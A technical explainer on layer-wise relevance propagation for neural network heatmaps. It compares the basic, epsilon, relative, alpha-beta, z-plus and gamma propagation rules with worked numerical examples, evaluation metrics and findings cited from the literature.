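# Layer-wise relevance propagation: the rules, how they are combined across layers, and the evidence for each choice

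## How relevance is passed back through a network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single decision of a trained neural network. If a network classifies a photograph as a rooster, LRP assigns every pixel a number, called its relevance, which is the pixel's share of the score for "rooster". Researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), TU Berlin and the University of Oslo introduced the method in 2015. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a short account by the developers at Fraunhofer HHI, describes two passes through the network. In the forward pass, the network makes its prediction as usual. In the backward pass, the software carries the output score back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. At each layer, a formula called a propagation rule determines how the score is divided. There are several such rules, and they produce different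 explanations of the same decision.

### The forward pass

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron takes the numbers that the layer below puts out, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. It then applies an activation function to the sum. Most work on LRP concerns networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one by zero. Write a_i for the activation (the output value) of neuron i in the lower layer, w_ij for the weight on its connection to neuron j in the layer above, and b_j for the bias of neuron j. Then

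a_j = max(0, Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j).

The product z_ij = a_i w_ij is the contribution that neuron i sends to neuron j.

One small example can illustrate all the rules. Suppose a neuron has three inputs with activations 1.5, 1 and 3.5, weights 2, 1 and −1, and no bias. The first two inputs contribute 3 and 1, and the third contributes −3.5, which cancels most of their total of 4. The sum is 0.5, which the ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive.

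Neurons connect to the layer below in two main ways. In a dense, or fully connected, layer, each neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives input from only a small patch, often three positions by three. Neurons at different positions use the same weights, so the layer in effect slides one small pattern detector, or filter, across the whole image. An image classifier usually begins with a stack of convolutional layers and ends with a few dense ones. Researchers have tested many LRP rules on VGG-16, a network with 16 layers and 138 million weights that needs about 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one image of 224 by 224 pixels. Samek, Arras and colleagues give these figures in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* to show how hard it is to explain such a model's decisions.

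The last layer has one neuron per class. Each neuron's raw output is called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits of all classes into probabilities. LRP starts from the logit of a single class rather than its probability, which also depends on the logits of the other classes. The user can start from any class, such as the one the network chose or the correct one when the network was wrong, and so get separate explanations for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph.

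The explanation is a heatmap, an image in which colour shows the relevance of each pixel. For a colour photograph, the software usually adds up the relevance of a pixel's red, green and blue values. Positive relevance marks evidence for the class, and negative relevance evidence against it. Samek and colleagues give the example of a classifier for urban scenes, where one would expect buildings and cars to receive positive scores and trees negative ones.

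### The gradient, and why it is not enough

An older way to make a heatmap uses the gradient, which gives, for each input, how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. For the neuron above, the gradient is the list of weights, (2, 1, −1), so raising the first activation by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2.

The gradient explains a change in the output, but a user may want an explanation of the output itself. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two questions about a picture of a car: "what makes this image more/less a car?" and "what makes this image a car?" The second question is easy to answer for a linear model, which is one weighted sum with no ReLU. Each input's relevance is its weight times its value, and these relevances add up to the output minus the bias.

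A single linear approximation of a whole deep network is a poor one because the network is nonlinear. Sometimes inputs matter only jointly. For example, near zero, the function f(x, y) = x · y can't be sensibly split into a part due to x and a part due to y. Depth also causes gradient shattering, in which the gradient varies almost like noise between nearby inputs, so any heatmap built directly on it is noisy too. LRP avoids approximating the whole network at once by handling one layer at a time, where the function is only a weighted sum and a ReLU. It computes a whole heatmap with about as much computation as one backward pass.

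### Dividing relevance at one layer

Suppose every neuron j in some layer already has its relevance R_j. LRP cuts R_j into shares, one for each input of that neuron, and then gives each lower neuron i the sum of the shares it receives from above:

R_i = Σ_j ( q_ij / Σ_k q_kj ) R_j.

Here k runs over all the inputs of neuron j, and q_ij is a version of the contribution z_ij. Propagation rules differ almost entirely in their choice of q. The basic rule, LRP-0, uses q_ij = z_ij. Other rules enlarge the positive contributions, drop the negative ones, or leave out the activation or the weight.

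The fractions for each neuron add up to one, so the total relevance in each layer equals the total in the layer above, all the way back to the logit. This property is called conservation. Montavon and colleagues compare it to electric current in a circuit, where the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out, so the same is true of the whole circuit.

A neuron's bias is part of its weighted sum, so LRP-0 assigns it a share of the relevance, even though it is not an input and corresponds to no pixel. If the example neuron has a bias of 0.5, its sum becomes 1. Out of one unit of relevance, the three inputs then receive 3, 1 and −3.5, which total 0.5, and the bias receives the other 0.5. Samek and colleagues therefore write conservation with an "approximately equal" sign. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural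 Networks*, restore exact equality by treating each bias as an extra input with value 1 and counting the relevance it receives. On VGG-16, their totals then match the logit to within rounding error, but the rules differ in how much of the output they assign to the biases, and that part never reaches the heatmap.

Conservation is a weak constraint. For a neuron with three inputs, a rule that gives each input a third of the relevance conserves it, and so does a rule that gives everything to the first input. Gibaru and Nyiri treat a rule as the choice of a reference, a set of numbers on the connections taken from the forward pass. They prove that once the reference is fixed, exactly one conserving flow of relevance matches it. When the reference includes negative numbers, the match must constrain signs as well as sizes. If a neuron's two inputs have reference shares (2, −1), the shares (2/3,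 1/3) have the same relative sizes and also add up to one, so only the condition on signs excludes them. The theorem does not determine which reference to use, and Gibaru and Nyiri state that it does not guarantee a faithful heatmap.

### What LRP-0 does to the example

Let the example neuron, again without a bias, hold one unit of relevance. LRP-0 divides each contribution by the sum, 0.5:

- first input: 3 / 0.5 = 6
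- second input: 1 / 0.5 = 2
- third input: −3.5 / 0.5 = −7

The shares (6, 2, −7) add up to the neuron's one unit of relevance, as required, but their absolute values add up to 15. Here, the near-cancellation in the forward pass produces large positive and negative scores. The shares are also sensitive to small changes in activation. If the third activation rises from 3.5 to 3.9, the sum of the contributions falls to 0.1 and the same unit of relevance splits into (30, 10, −39).

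In a full network, the damage is smaller than these figures suggest. When LRP-0 also runs in all the layers above, a weakly active neuron receives little relevance, and the final map in a ReLU network equals the gradient multiplied by the input values (gradient × input), so the scores do not explode. However, the cancellation remains, and the map is still exposed to gradient shattering. Gibaru and Nyiri perturbed the input to VGG-16 with a standard deviation of 0.00001, and the LRP-0 map changed by 1.5%, compared with 0.06 to 0.11% for the other rules they tried. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) inspected heatmaps from the same network in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* and found the LRP-0 map so intricate that they thought it would be hard to use for further analysis.

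The other rules address LRP-0's problems. Each produces steadier relevance shares, a cleaner heatmap, or a sensible treatment of inputs that LRP-0 handles poorly, but is less closely tied than LRP-0 to the function that the network computes. The main dispute about these rules is whether the cleaner heatmap still reflects the model.

### Why one rule may not suit every layer

Early applications of LRP used the same rule at every layer, from the output down to the pixels. But the layers differ in ways that affect how relevance should be divided.

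Layers differ in the inputs they receive. After a ReLU, every activation is zero or positive, so the sign of a contribution is the sign of its weight, and a rule that sorts contributions by sign has a clear meaning. Pixel values can be negative once they are rescaled for the network, and a negative weight on a negative pixel yields a positive contribution. A pixel whose value is exactly zero gets no relevance from LRP-0, even if the network depends on it. Montavon and colleagues therefore list separate rules for ReLU activations, for pixel intensities with known limits, and for inputs that can take any real value.

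A convolutional neuron receives input from only a small patch, so even a crude rule that splits relevance equally among its inputs keeps the relevance in roughly the right place. In a dense layer, the same rule would spread every neuron's relevance over the entire layer below and erase all information about position, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues call it unsuitable there. Convolutional layers, however, stack deeply and their patches overlap, so one pixel collects relevance along many routes with mixed signs. Samek and colleagues consider it hard to determine the positive or negative effect of each pixel in such a stack, and more practical to assign relevance to a group of neighbouring pixels by favouring positive contributions.

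The choice of rule also depends on how far a layer is from the output. The top layers separate one class from another, often through negative weights, so a rule that plays down negative contributions there can blur the distinction. In lower layers, suppressing noise matters more. Kohlbrenner and colleagues inspected VGG-16 heatmaps made with a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. Applying it in the lower layers removed the noise of LRP-0, but when they applied it in the upper layers, the heatmaps no longer singled out the object.

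A composite is an assignment of rules to layers according to their type and position. Kohlbrenner and colleagues call the practice a "composite strategy" and say it had become the norm without anyone having measured its benefit. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) describes Zennit, an LRP library that represents a composite as a function that takes a layer's properties and returns a rule. Zennit has a built-in template that treats the first layer separately, and it provides some composites as named presets.

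A composite requires a choice of rule for each layer, and some rules also have a numerical setting that the user can choose separately for each layer, so a network with 16 layers allows a very large number of combinations. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) calls the rule for each layer "a design choice that should be justified". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) go further, arguing that a heatmap can be interpreted only in relation to such choices and that researchers should report them with it.

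### How researchers score heatmaps

There is no agreed standard for justifying a choice of rules. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) sort the existing measures into five classes in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, and warn that the measures have partly conflicting aims.

Perturbation faithfulness measures whether the pixels with high relevance are the ones the model uses. The usual procedure, pixel flipping, replaces pixels with black or an average colour, starting with the most relevant, and records the class score after each replacement. A fast drop in the score counts as evidence of faithfulness. Montavon and colleagues caution that the result depends partly on how the pixels are removed.

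Localization is how much of the relevance falls on the object that the class label names. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that lies inside the object's outline. Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the k highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the outline, where k is the number of pixels the outline contains. Both measures are meaningful only if the model relies on the object rather than its surroundings. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this for their two networks by covering either the object or the background with the mean colour, and found that covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background did.

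Sparseness measures how few pixels hold most of the relevance. It is commonly calculated with the Gini index, a measure of inequality. A sparse map is easy to read but may highlight the wrong pixels.

A method is robust if its heatmap changes little when the image changes slightly. Researchers measure this by sampling many nearby inputs and taking the average change in the heatmap (Avg-Sensitivity) or the largest (Max-Sensitivity). A method that returned the same heatmap for every image would get a perfect score.

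The random-logit test checks for a related failure, a heatmap that hardly depends on the class. It compares the heatmap for the correct class with one for a class picked at random, and class sensitivity is high when the two differ. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) used this test on a range of methods in *When Explanations Lie*. To show why it is needed, they explained the same picture once as "Persian cat" and once as "King Charles spaniel", and the two VGG-16 heatmaps were almost identical under a rule that keeps only positive contributions.

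### Kinds of evidence

The evidence for each rule varies widely in strength. An algebraic proof can show that two rules give the same result, or that a rule conserves relevance, but not that the shares of relevance reflect what the model uses. Comparing two networks that compute the same function with different layers shows how much a heatmap depends on the way the network is written. Looking at heatmaps reveals gross noise quickly, but viewers may prefer the map that matches their expectations. Localization tests replace that impression with a number, but they assume that the model uses the object.

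Tasks with known answers rely less on that assumption. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) compares single rules and mixtures of rules on questions about computer-generated scenes, where the objects needed for each answer are known in advance. These scenes are much simpler than photographs. A search driven by quality metrics can cover far more combinations of rules than a person could inspect, but the combination it selects is only as good as the metric. Pruning experiments delete the parts of a network with the least relevance and check whether the network stays accurate, which tests relevance inside the network rather than at the pixels. A rule can do well at pruning but less well at the pixels. Samek and colleagues report that the rule that counts only positive contributions works very well for pruning but tends to give image heatmaps that are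 not selective enough.

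## The basic rule and the epsilon rule

Using LRP-0 in every layer of a ReLU network provably gives gradient × input, which keeps the gradient's noise. The epsilon rule adds a term to the denominator of LRP-0, which reduces the influence of weakly active neurons.

### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

Write z_j = Σ_i a_i w_ij + b_j for the sum that neuron j computes before its ReLU, including the bias. LRP-0 is then

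R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) R_j.

The proof starts at the output and works down. In every layer, the relevance of a neuron turns out to be its activation times a factor c_j,

R_j = a_j c_j,

and c_j is the derivative of the explained logit with respect to a_j.

This holds at the output, where the relevance is the logit itself. The factor there is 1, and so is the derivative of the logit with respect to itself. Now suppose that it holds for the neurons j in some layer. Substituting a_j c_j for R_j in the rule gives, for the layer below,

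R_i = a_i Σ_j w_ij (a_j / z_j) c_j.

If neuron j is active, the ReLU has left its sum unchanged, so a_j = z_j and the fraction is 1. If neuron j is inactive, a_j is zero and the term vanishes. So R_i again has the form a_i c_i, with

c_i = Σ_j w_ij c_j, summed over the active neurons j only.

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, uses the same formula. It multiplies the derivative at each neuron j by the slope of the ReLU (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if not) and by the weight w_ij, then adds up the results. Both calculations also start from 1, so they agree in every layer. The relevance of a pixel is therefore its value times the derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel.

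The example neuron has input activations (1.5, 1, 3.5), weights (2, 1, −1) and a sum of 0.5. If it is the only input to a logit, with weight 4, the logit is 2 and so is the neuron's relevance. LRP-0 therefore doubles the shares (6, 2, −7) to (12, 4, −14). The gradient of the logit with respect to the activations is 4 times the neuron's weights, or (8, 4, −4), and multiplying it by the activations also gives (12, 4, −14). Dividing by the small sum of 0.5 does no harm here because the neuron's relevance is proportional to that sum.

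*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) contains an early version of the proof, which also covers max-pooling layers. These layers pass on only the largest value in each small patch, and both methods send all the relevance to the position that held that value. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that the result also lets a program compute LRP-0 with ordinary gradient software, without any division.

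### When the two differ

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved a more general result in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. For any activation function f, LRP-0 equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the slope f′(z) at every neuron. For a ReLU, the ratio equals the slope, so LRP-0 equals the input times the ordinary gradient. For tanh, an S-shaped function that passes through zero, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, so the result is still closely related to the gradient.

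By contrast, the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, equals 0.5 at zero, so the ratio of output to input grows without limit as z approaches zero. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues trained small networks with four different activation functions to recognize handwritten digits. With the sigmoid, and with softplus, a smoothed ReLU that is also positive at zero, LRP concentrated the relevance on a few pixels and the maps were not meaningful.

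The denominator must also include the bias. With a bias of 0.5, the example neuron's inputs receive (3, 1, −3.5), which matches gradient × input. A program that leaves the bias out divides by 0.5 instead of 1 and gets (6, 2, −7). These values are too large by a factor of two, and the factor differs from neuron to neuron, so the final map is no longer proportional to gradient × input.

### Gradient shattering

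In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied gradient noise in untrained networks with random weights. Their simplest network had one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted from one input to the next like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to its neighbours.

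This happens because different inputs switch on different ReLUs. The gradient is a sum over all the paths from the input to the output on which every neuron is active, and each path adds the product of its weights. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that an input activates half of the neurons in each layer and that a quarter are active for both of two given inputs, so half of the neurons active for one input are also active for the other. The fraction of active paths that the two inputs share therefore halves with every layer. With random weights, only the shared paths make the two gradients similar, so the correlation between the gradients at a neuron L layers below the output is 1/2^L, or 1/8 for three layers and about 1/1,000 for ten.

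Skip connections, which carry a signal past some of the layers, slow this decay. In networks that combine them with batch normalization, which rescales the activations, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L.

This theory explains only part of the noise in heatmaps. The theorem concerns fully connected networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The theorem also compares the gradient at two different inputs, whereas a grainy heatmap varies between neighbouring pixels of one image.

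Ancona and colleagues tested relevance scores on trained image classifiers by setting random groups of pixels to zero and checking whether the change in the class score matched the group's total relevance. On Inception V3, a deep network for photographs, LRP and the other gradient-based methods poorly predicted whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. Ancona and colleagues link these errors to the fine-grained noise in the heatmaps. LRP-0 accurately reflects the gradient, but in such a network the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to how the score changes when pixels are set to zero.

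Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values does not fix this. It often makes a map look sharper, but Ancona and colleagues caution that some of the sharpness may come from the image rather than from the network.

### The epsilon rule

The epsilon rule moves every denominator away from zero by a positive amount ε:

R_i = Σ_j [ a_i w_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) ] R_j.

The sign of the added term, called the stabilizer, matters when the sum is negative. For a neuron with a sum of −0.4 and an ε of 0.5, the stabilizer makes the denominator −0.9. Adding ε without the sign would make it +0.1, which would reverse the sign of every share and make the shares four times as large as under LRP-0. A sum of −0.5 would then cause a division by zero. Software must also treat the sign of zero as +1, or a sum of exactly zero would still cause an error.

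Many published formulas and programs omit the sign. Ancona and colleagues include it in their formula but not in their sample code. In a plain ReLU network the omission is usually harmless, because a hidden neuron with a negative sum is inactive and has no relevance to pass on. The omission can distort the result when the user explains a class with a negative logit, or when a layer has no ReLU after it.

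The proof for LRP-0 also shows what ε does in a ReLU network. If every layer uses the epsilon rule, the same steps lead to

c_i = Σ_j w_ij · [ z_j / (z_j + ε) ] · c_j, summed over the active neurons j.

The only change from the gradient is the fraction in the middle, which multiplies everything that passes through neuron j. With ε = 0.5, a neuron with a sum of 0.5 keeps half of its relevance, and a neuron with a sum of 5 keeps 91%. The fraction rises gradually from zero, whereas a ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when the neuron activates. A neuron that is barely active therefore has little effect on the heatmap, which removes some of the abrupt changes that cause gradient shattering.

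For the example neuron without a bias, ε = 0.5 raises the denominator from 0.5 to 1, so one unit of relevance splits into (3, 1, −3.5) instead of (6, 2, −7). The shares now add up to 0.5. The other half is lost, so the pixel scores add up to less than the logit. Unlike the share assigned to a bias, this lost relevance can't be attributed to any part of the network.

The epsilon rule makes the shares more stable. When the third activation rises from 3.5 to 3.9, they become about (5, 1.7, −6.5) instead of (30, 10, −39), and the neuron passes on only a sixth of its relevance. The rule shrinks the shares when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel, but the proportions among them, including between positive and negative inputs, are the same as under the basic rule.

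Samek and colleagues justify the rule with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus its slope there times the distance from that point. Using the origin, where all activations are zero, as the reference point gives the LRP-0 shares. The origin is far from any real input, and they argue that this brings irrelevant factors into the explanation. The epsilon rule moves the reference point towards the actual activations. For the example neuron with ε = 0.5, it lies halfway, at (0.75, 0.5, 1.75), where the neuron's sum is 0.25. The rule explains only the rise from 0.25 to 0.5, so the first 0.25 is the half that disappears.

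Even with the stabilizer, the rule resembles the gradient in how the size of the network's weights affects the error of averaged heatmaps. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, studied averaging the heatmaps of many slightly altered copies of an image. For the methods they analysed, the error of the average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of copies. The constant multiplying this rate depends on the size of the weights for gradients and the epsilon rule, but not for the alpha-beta rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately.

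Binder and colleagues also used 1,000 photographs to compare the averages of two separate sets of noisy copies. On the network EfficientNet-V2-S, with 25 copies per set and after correction for scale, the two averages for gradient × input were typically 6.5 times as far apart as those for a rule that uses only positive contributions. Gradient × input is only a stand-in for LRP-0 on this network, which does not use ReLUs.

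### How large epsilon should be

Epsilon (ε) can serve two purposes, depending on its size. A value such as 0.000001 only prevents division by zero. A neuron with a sum of 0.5 then keeps 99.9998% of its relevance, and the heatmap is practically the same as that of LRP-0. A value comparable to the sums in the layer filters out weakly active neurons. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) describes the effect of a large ε as keeping only the most salient factors of the explanation. Two studies that report using "LRP-ε" may therefore have used very different methods.

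Filtering loses more relevance as the number of layers grows. If every neuron passes on 91% of the relevance it receives, only 39% remains after ten layers.

If the only aim is to avoid division by zero, it is better to compute gradient × input directly. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* warns that even a small stabilizer is somewhat arbitrary and may add noise or weaken the explanation, especially where the denominator is small.

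A fixed ε has another drawback for filtering, because its effect depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The network still computes the same function, but the heatmap changes. A sum of 0.5 becomes 5, so with ε = 0.5 the neuron keeps 91% of its relevance instead of 50%.

Scaling ε to the layer avoids this problem if the whole layer changes scale together. Grégoire Montavon, one of LRP's original developers, does this in the 2019 version of the code of *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016). The code sets ε to a constant times the root mean square of all the sums in a layer, a measure of their typical size. The constant is 0.1 for a small network that recognizes digits and 0.25 for VGG-16. In a VGG-16 layer whose typical sum is 2, ε is 0.5. A neuron with a sum of 2 then keeps 80% of its relevance,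 and one with a sum of 0.2 keeps 29%.

Montavon applies this larger ε only to the upper convolutional and pooling layers of VGG-16. The dense layers above them use LRP-0, with 10⁻⁹ added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The code adds a positive ε even when the denominator is negative. This is harmless in the VGG-16 example because the explained class, "castle", has a logit of about 11 and inactive neurons carry no relevance.

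These constants are choices that produced good-looking heatmaps, and the tutorial reports no measurements to support them. Other researchers have since used quality metrics to search for the best values.

### Dense layers and text models

Practitioners use LRP-0 and the epsilon rule mainly near the output, where little gradient shattering can build up. The formula of Balduzzi and colleagues gives a correlation between gradients of 1/8 three layers below the output and 1/65,536 sixteen layers below. Both rules also keep the full effect of negative weights, which the top layers use to tell similar classes apart. The rules' closeness to the gradient is an advantage here because the function from the top layers to the logit is fairly simple.

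Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for such simple functions, for example the very top layers. They observed that the epsilon rule works well in dense layers and the topmost convolutional layers, because the stabilizer drives the relevance of weak neurons to zero and leaves a sparser explanation. Montavon's code starts this filtering lower, below the dense layers. Both recommendations put the signed rules at the top but differ on where a large ε should begin, and both are based on inspection. Later localization tests confirmed that using LRP-0 in every layer is a poor choice for photographs.

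Text models are the main exception to the advice against using one signed rule throughout. Arras and colleagues report that the epsilon rule with a small ε works well for convolutional networks that classify text, and researchers have also used it widely in recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. One reason is that many of these models are shallow. Ancona and colleagues tested a very shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. It behaved almost like a linear model, and all the methods they compared, including LRP, predicted the effect of removing words almost perfectly.

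Negative relevance is also useful for text. In a review that contains both praise and complaints, it shows which words counted against the prediction. Networks represent words as lists of numbers that can be positive or negative, so the sign of a contribution depends on the input as well as the weight. This weakens the case for rules that favour positive contributions.

LRP needs one adjustment for recurrent networks such as long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which multiply signals by gates. Gates are sigmoid neurons that control how much of a signal passes. Arras and colleagues describe a rule that gives all the relevance of each product to the signal and none to the gate, so relevance never passes through the sigmoid, for which Ancona and colleagues found that LRP fails. The remaining activations are usually tanh, which can be negative, so the stabilizer needs its sign factor.

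### Relative LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, propose to do without the division. They attribute the poor heatmaps of LRP-0 mainly to small denominators, and they object that the other rules require settings, or mixtures of rules, that depend on the dataset. Their rule has no such setting:

R_i = C · a_i Σ_j w_ij R_j.

The constant C depends only on the numbers of neurons and connections. In a dense layer, it is 1 divided by the number of inputs.

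Their diagnosis is only partly right. In a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 throughout, each small denominator cancels against an equally small activation, as long as the denominator includes the bias. The formula that Nyiri and Gibaru give for LRP-0 leaves the bias out of the denominator. If a neuron's inputs contribute a total of 0.01 and its bias is 0.5, its activation is 0.51, and dividing by 0.01 instead of 0.51 makes its shares 51 times too large. Including the bias solves this numerical problem, and the noise that remains comes from the gradient rather than the division.

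Relative LRP is also closely related to the epsilon rule. If ε is far larger than every sum z_j in a layer, the denominator z_j + ε is almost equal to ε for every active neuron, and the epsilon rule becomes a_i Σ_j w_ij R_j divided by ε. This is Relative LRP up to a constant, so Relative LRP in effect uses an infinite ε and doesn't require tuning it.

As a result, strongly active neurons dominate the heatmap. Suppose two neurons have no bias and hold one unit of relevance each, and their sums are 5 and 0.5. Under LRP-0, each passes on one unit, but under relative LRP, the stronger neuron passes on ten times as much as the weaker one. This happens in every layer, so each path through the network is weighted in proportion to the product of all the activations along it. Nyiri and Gibaru write that their method satisfies conservation up to a multiplicative factor, but this factor differs from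 neuron to neuron. The scores can rank the pixels, but they are not shares of the logit in the way that LRP-0 scores are.

To test whether such a rule could still find the pixels that matter, Nyiri and Gibaru set all but the highest-relevance inputs to zero and measured how often the network still chose the right class. On photographs of cats and dogs, with 15% of the inputs left, the network was right 81% of the time under Relative LRP and at most 62% under the other rules. Guessing would give about 50%. On 2,000 synthetic images from 1,000 classes, Relative LRP again gave the highest accuracy on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50. The epsilon rule gave the lowest accuracy on the two VGG networks, about 2.5% with a quarter of the pixels left.

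These comparisons favour the new method because each competing rule was used alone in all layers, whereas practitioners usually combine rules, as Nyiri and Gibaru note. For the epsilon rule they list values of 0.01 and 0.001, which are probably too small to filter much. The natural comparison would be a large ε scaled to each layer, since Relative LRP is the extreme case of that approach. On ResNet-50, they report that the epsilon rule caused numerical overflow unless ε was above 1, and that the resulting maps were bad. Their formula for this rule omits the bias and the sign of the stabilizer. If their code follows the formula, either omission could contribute to the overflow.

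Relative LRP also requires some division. In ResNet-50, the relevance of a skip connection can differ greatly in size from that of the layers it bypasses, so Nyiri and Gibaru divide by the totals of both branches to bring them to a common scale. The experiments suggest that giving more weight to strongly active neurons helps find pixels that are sufficient for a classification, but they do not show that the method can replace a well-chosen combination of rules.

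## Rules that favour positive contributions: alpha-beta, z-plus and gamma

The epsilon rule reduces the relevance passed back through a neuron whose inputs nearly cancel, but it doesn't change the balance between positive and negative contributions. The alpha-beta, z-plus and gamma rules shift that balance towards the positive contributions. In image classifiers, this removes most of the visible noise.

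### The formulas

Let z⁺_ij equal the contribution z_ij if it is positive and zero otherwise, and let z⁻_ij equal z_ij if it is negative and zero otherwise. The alpha-beta rule is

R_i = Σ_j ( α · z⁺_ij / Σ_k z⁺_kj − β · z⁻_ij / Σ_k z⁻_kj ) R_j, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0.

For each unit of relevance that neuron j holds, its positive inputs together receive α and its negative inputs together receive −β. Within each group, each input's share is proportional to its contribution. The total is α − β, which equals one, so the rule conserves relevance.

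Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, under which negative contributions receive nothing:

R_i = Σ_j ( z⁺_ij / Σ_k z⁺_kj ) R_j.

The gamma rule keeps all contributions in one fraction but multiplies the positive ones by 1 + γ, where γ is zero or positive:

R_i = Σ_j [ (z_ij + γ z⁺_ij) / Σ_k (z_kj + γ z⁺_kj) ] R_j.

The example neuron has contributions of 3, 1 and −3.5. The z-plus rule divides the 3 and the 1 by their total of 4, which gives shares of (0.75, 0.25, 0). The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 doubles the positive shares and gives −1 to the input with the negative contribution. The gamma rule with γ = 0.25 changes the contributions to (3.75, 1.25, −3.5), which raises their sum from 0.5 to 1.5. With γ = 1, they become (6, 2, −3.5), with a sum of 4.5. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the third activation raised from 3.5 to 3.9.

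| Rule | Shares of one unit | Sum of absolute values | Shares after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (6, 2, −7) | 15 | (30, 10, −39) |
| gamma 0.25 | (2.5, 0.83, −2.33) | 5.67 | (3.41, 1.14, −3.55) |
| gamma 1 | (1.33, 0.44, −0.78) | 2.56 | (1.46, 0.49, −0.95) |
| alpha 2, beta 1 | (1.5, 0.5, −1) | 3 | (1.5, 0.5, −1) |
| z-plus | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 1 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |

Notation for the alpha-beta rule varies between papers. Binder and colleagues write 1 + β instead of α. Gibaru and Nyiri add the two terms instead of subtracting them and require α + β = 1, so α = 2, β = 1 becomes α = 2, β = −1. Putting their values into the formula above would triple the relevance at every layer and give positive scores to inputs that lowered the neuron's activation. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) points out that the rule's shares add up to one only if β = α − 1.

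### From the basic rule to z-plus

At γ = 0, the gamma rule is LRP-0. As γ grows, the enlarged positive contributions increasingly outweigh the negative ones, and the shares approach those of z-plus. For the example neuron, the shares are (0.81, 0.27, −0.09) at γ = 10 and (0.757, 0.252, −0.009) at γ = 100.

Gibaru and Nyiri show that LRP-0 is an alpha-beta rule whose α and β vary from neuron to neuron. If P is the total of a neuron's positive contributions and N is the size of its negative total, LRP-0 is equivalent to using α = P/(P − N) and β = N/(P − N). The example neuron has P = 4 and N = 3.5, which gives α = 8 and β = 7. The same formulas cover the gamma rule if (1 + γ)P replaces P. For this neuron, γ = 0.25 gives α = 3.33 and β = 2.33, and γ = 1 gives α = 1.78 and β = 0.78.

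The gamma rule lowers α and β most at neurons whose inputs nearly cancel, and hardly changes them at neurons with little inhibition. The alpha-beta rule uses the same α and β at every neuron, however weak the inhibition. If the third activation of the example neuron falls to 0.01, its contribution is only −0.01. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 still assigns it a share of −1, while the gamma rule with γ = 1 assigns it about −0.001.

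If the third activation falls to zero, no negative input remains to receive the −1. A program that drops the empty term returns (1.5, 0.5, 0), so the neuron passes on twice the relevance it received. In a small network that Gibaru and Nyiri work through by hand, this error raises the total relevance at the inputs from 6 to 18. They propose using z-plus at any neuron whose contributions are all positive. This restores conservation but can make the heatmap change abruptly. In a variant of their network, the scores of two inputs and a bias change from (6, 2, 2) to (22, −16, 4) as soon as one neuron supplies the first negative contribution.

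### Why the heatmaps are less noisy

When LRP-0 is used in every layer and a neuron's sum approaches zero, its shares grow as its relevance shrinks, so their product does not approach zero. A neuron that has only just become active therefore abruptly adds a pattern of positive and negative scores to the heatmap. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that the size of this jump depends on the contributions that cancel at the neuron, however small the change in the input.

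Under z-plus, each input receives a share of a neuron's relevance between 0 and 1. A neuron's effect on the heatmap therefore goes to zero as its relevance does, and the heatmap changes smoothly when a ReLU switches on. Jumps can still occur in max-pooling layers, where all the relevance moves to a new position when a different value becomes the largest.

The gamma rule also limits the size of the shares, which LRP-0 does not. If a ReLU neuron has no positive bias and is active, P is larger than N, so the denominator (1 + γ)P − N is larger than γP. The absolute values of the neuron's shares then add up to less than 1 + 2/γ, which is 9 for γ = 0.25 and 3 for γ = 1. Under the alpha-beta rule, they add up to 1 + 2β whenever the neuron has inputs of both signs.

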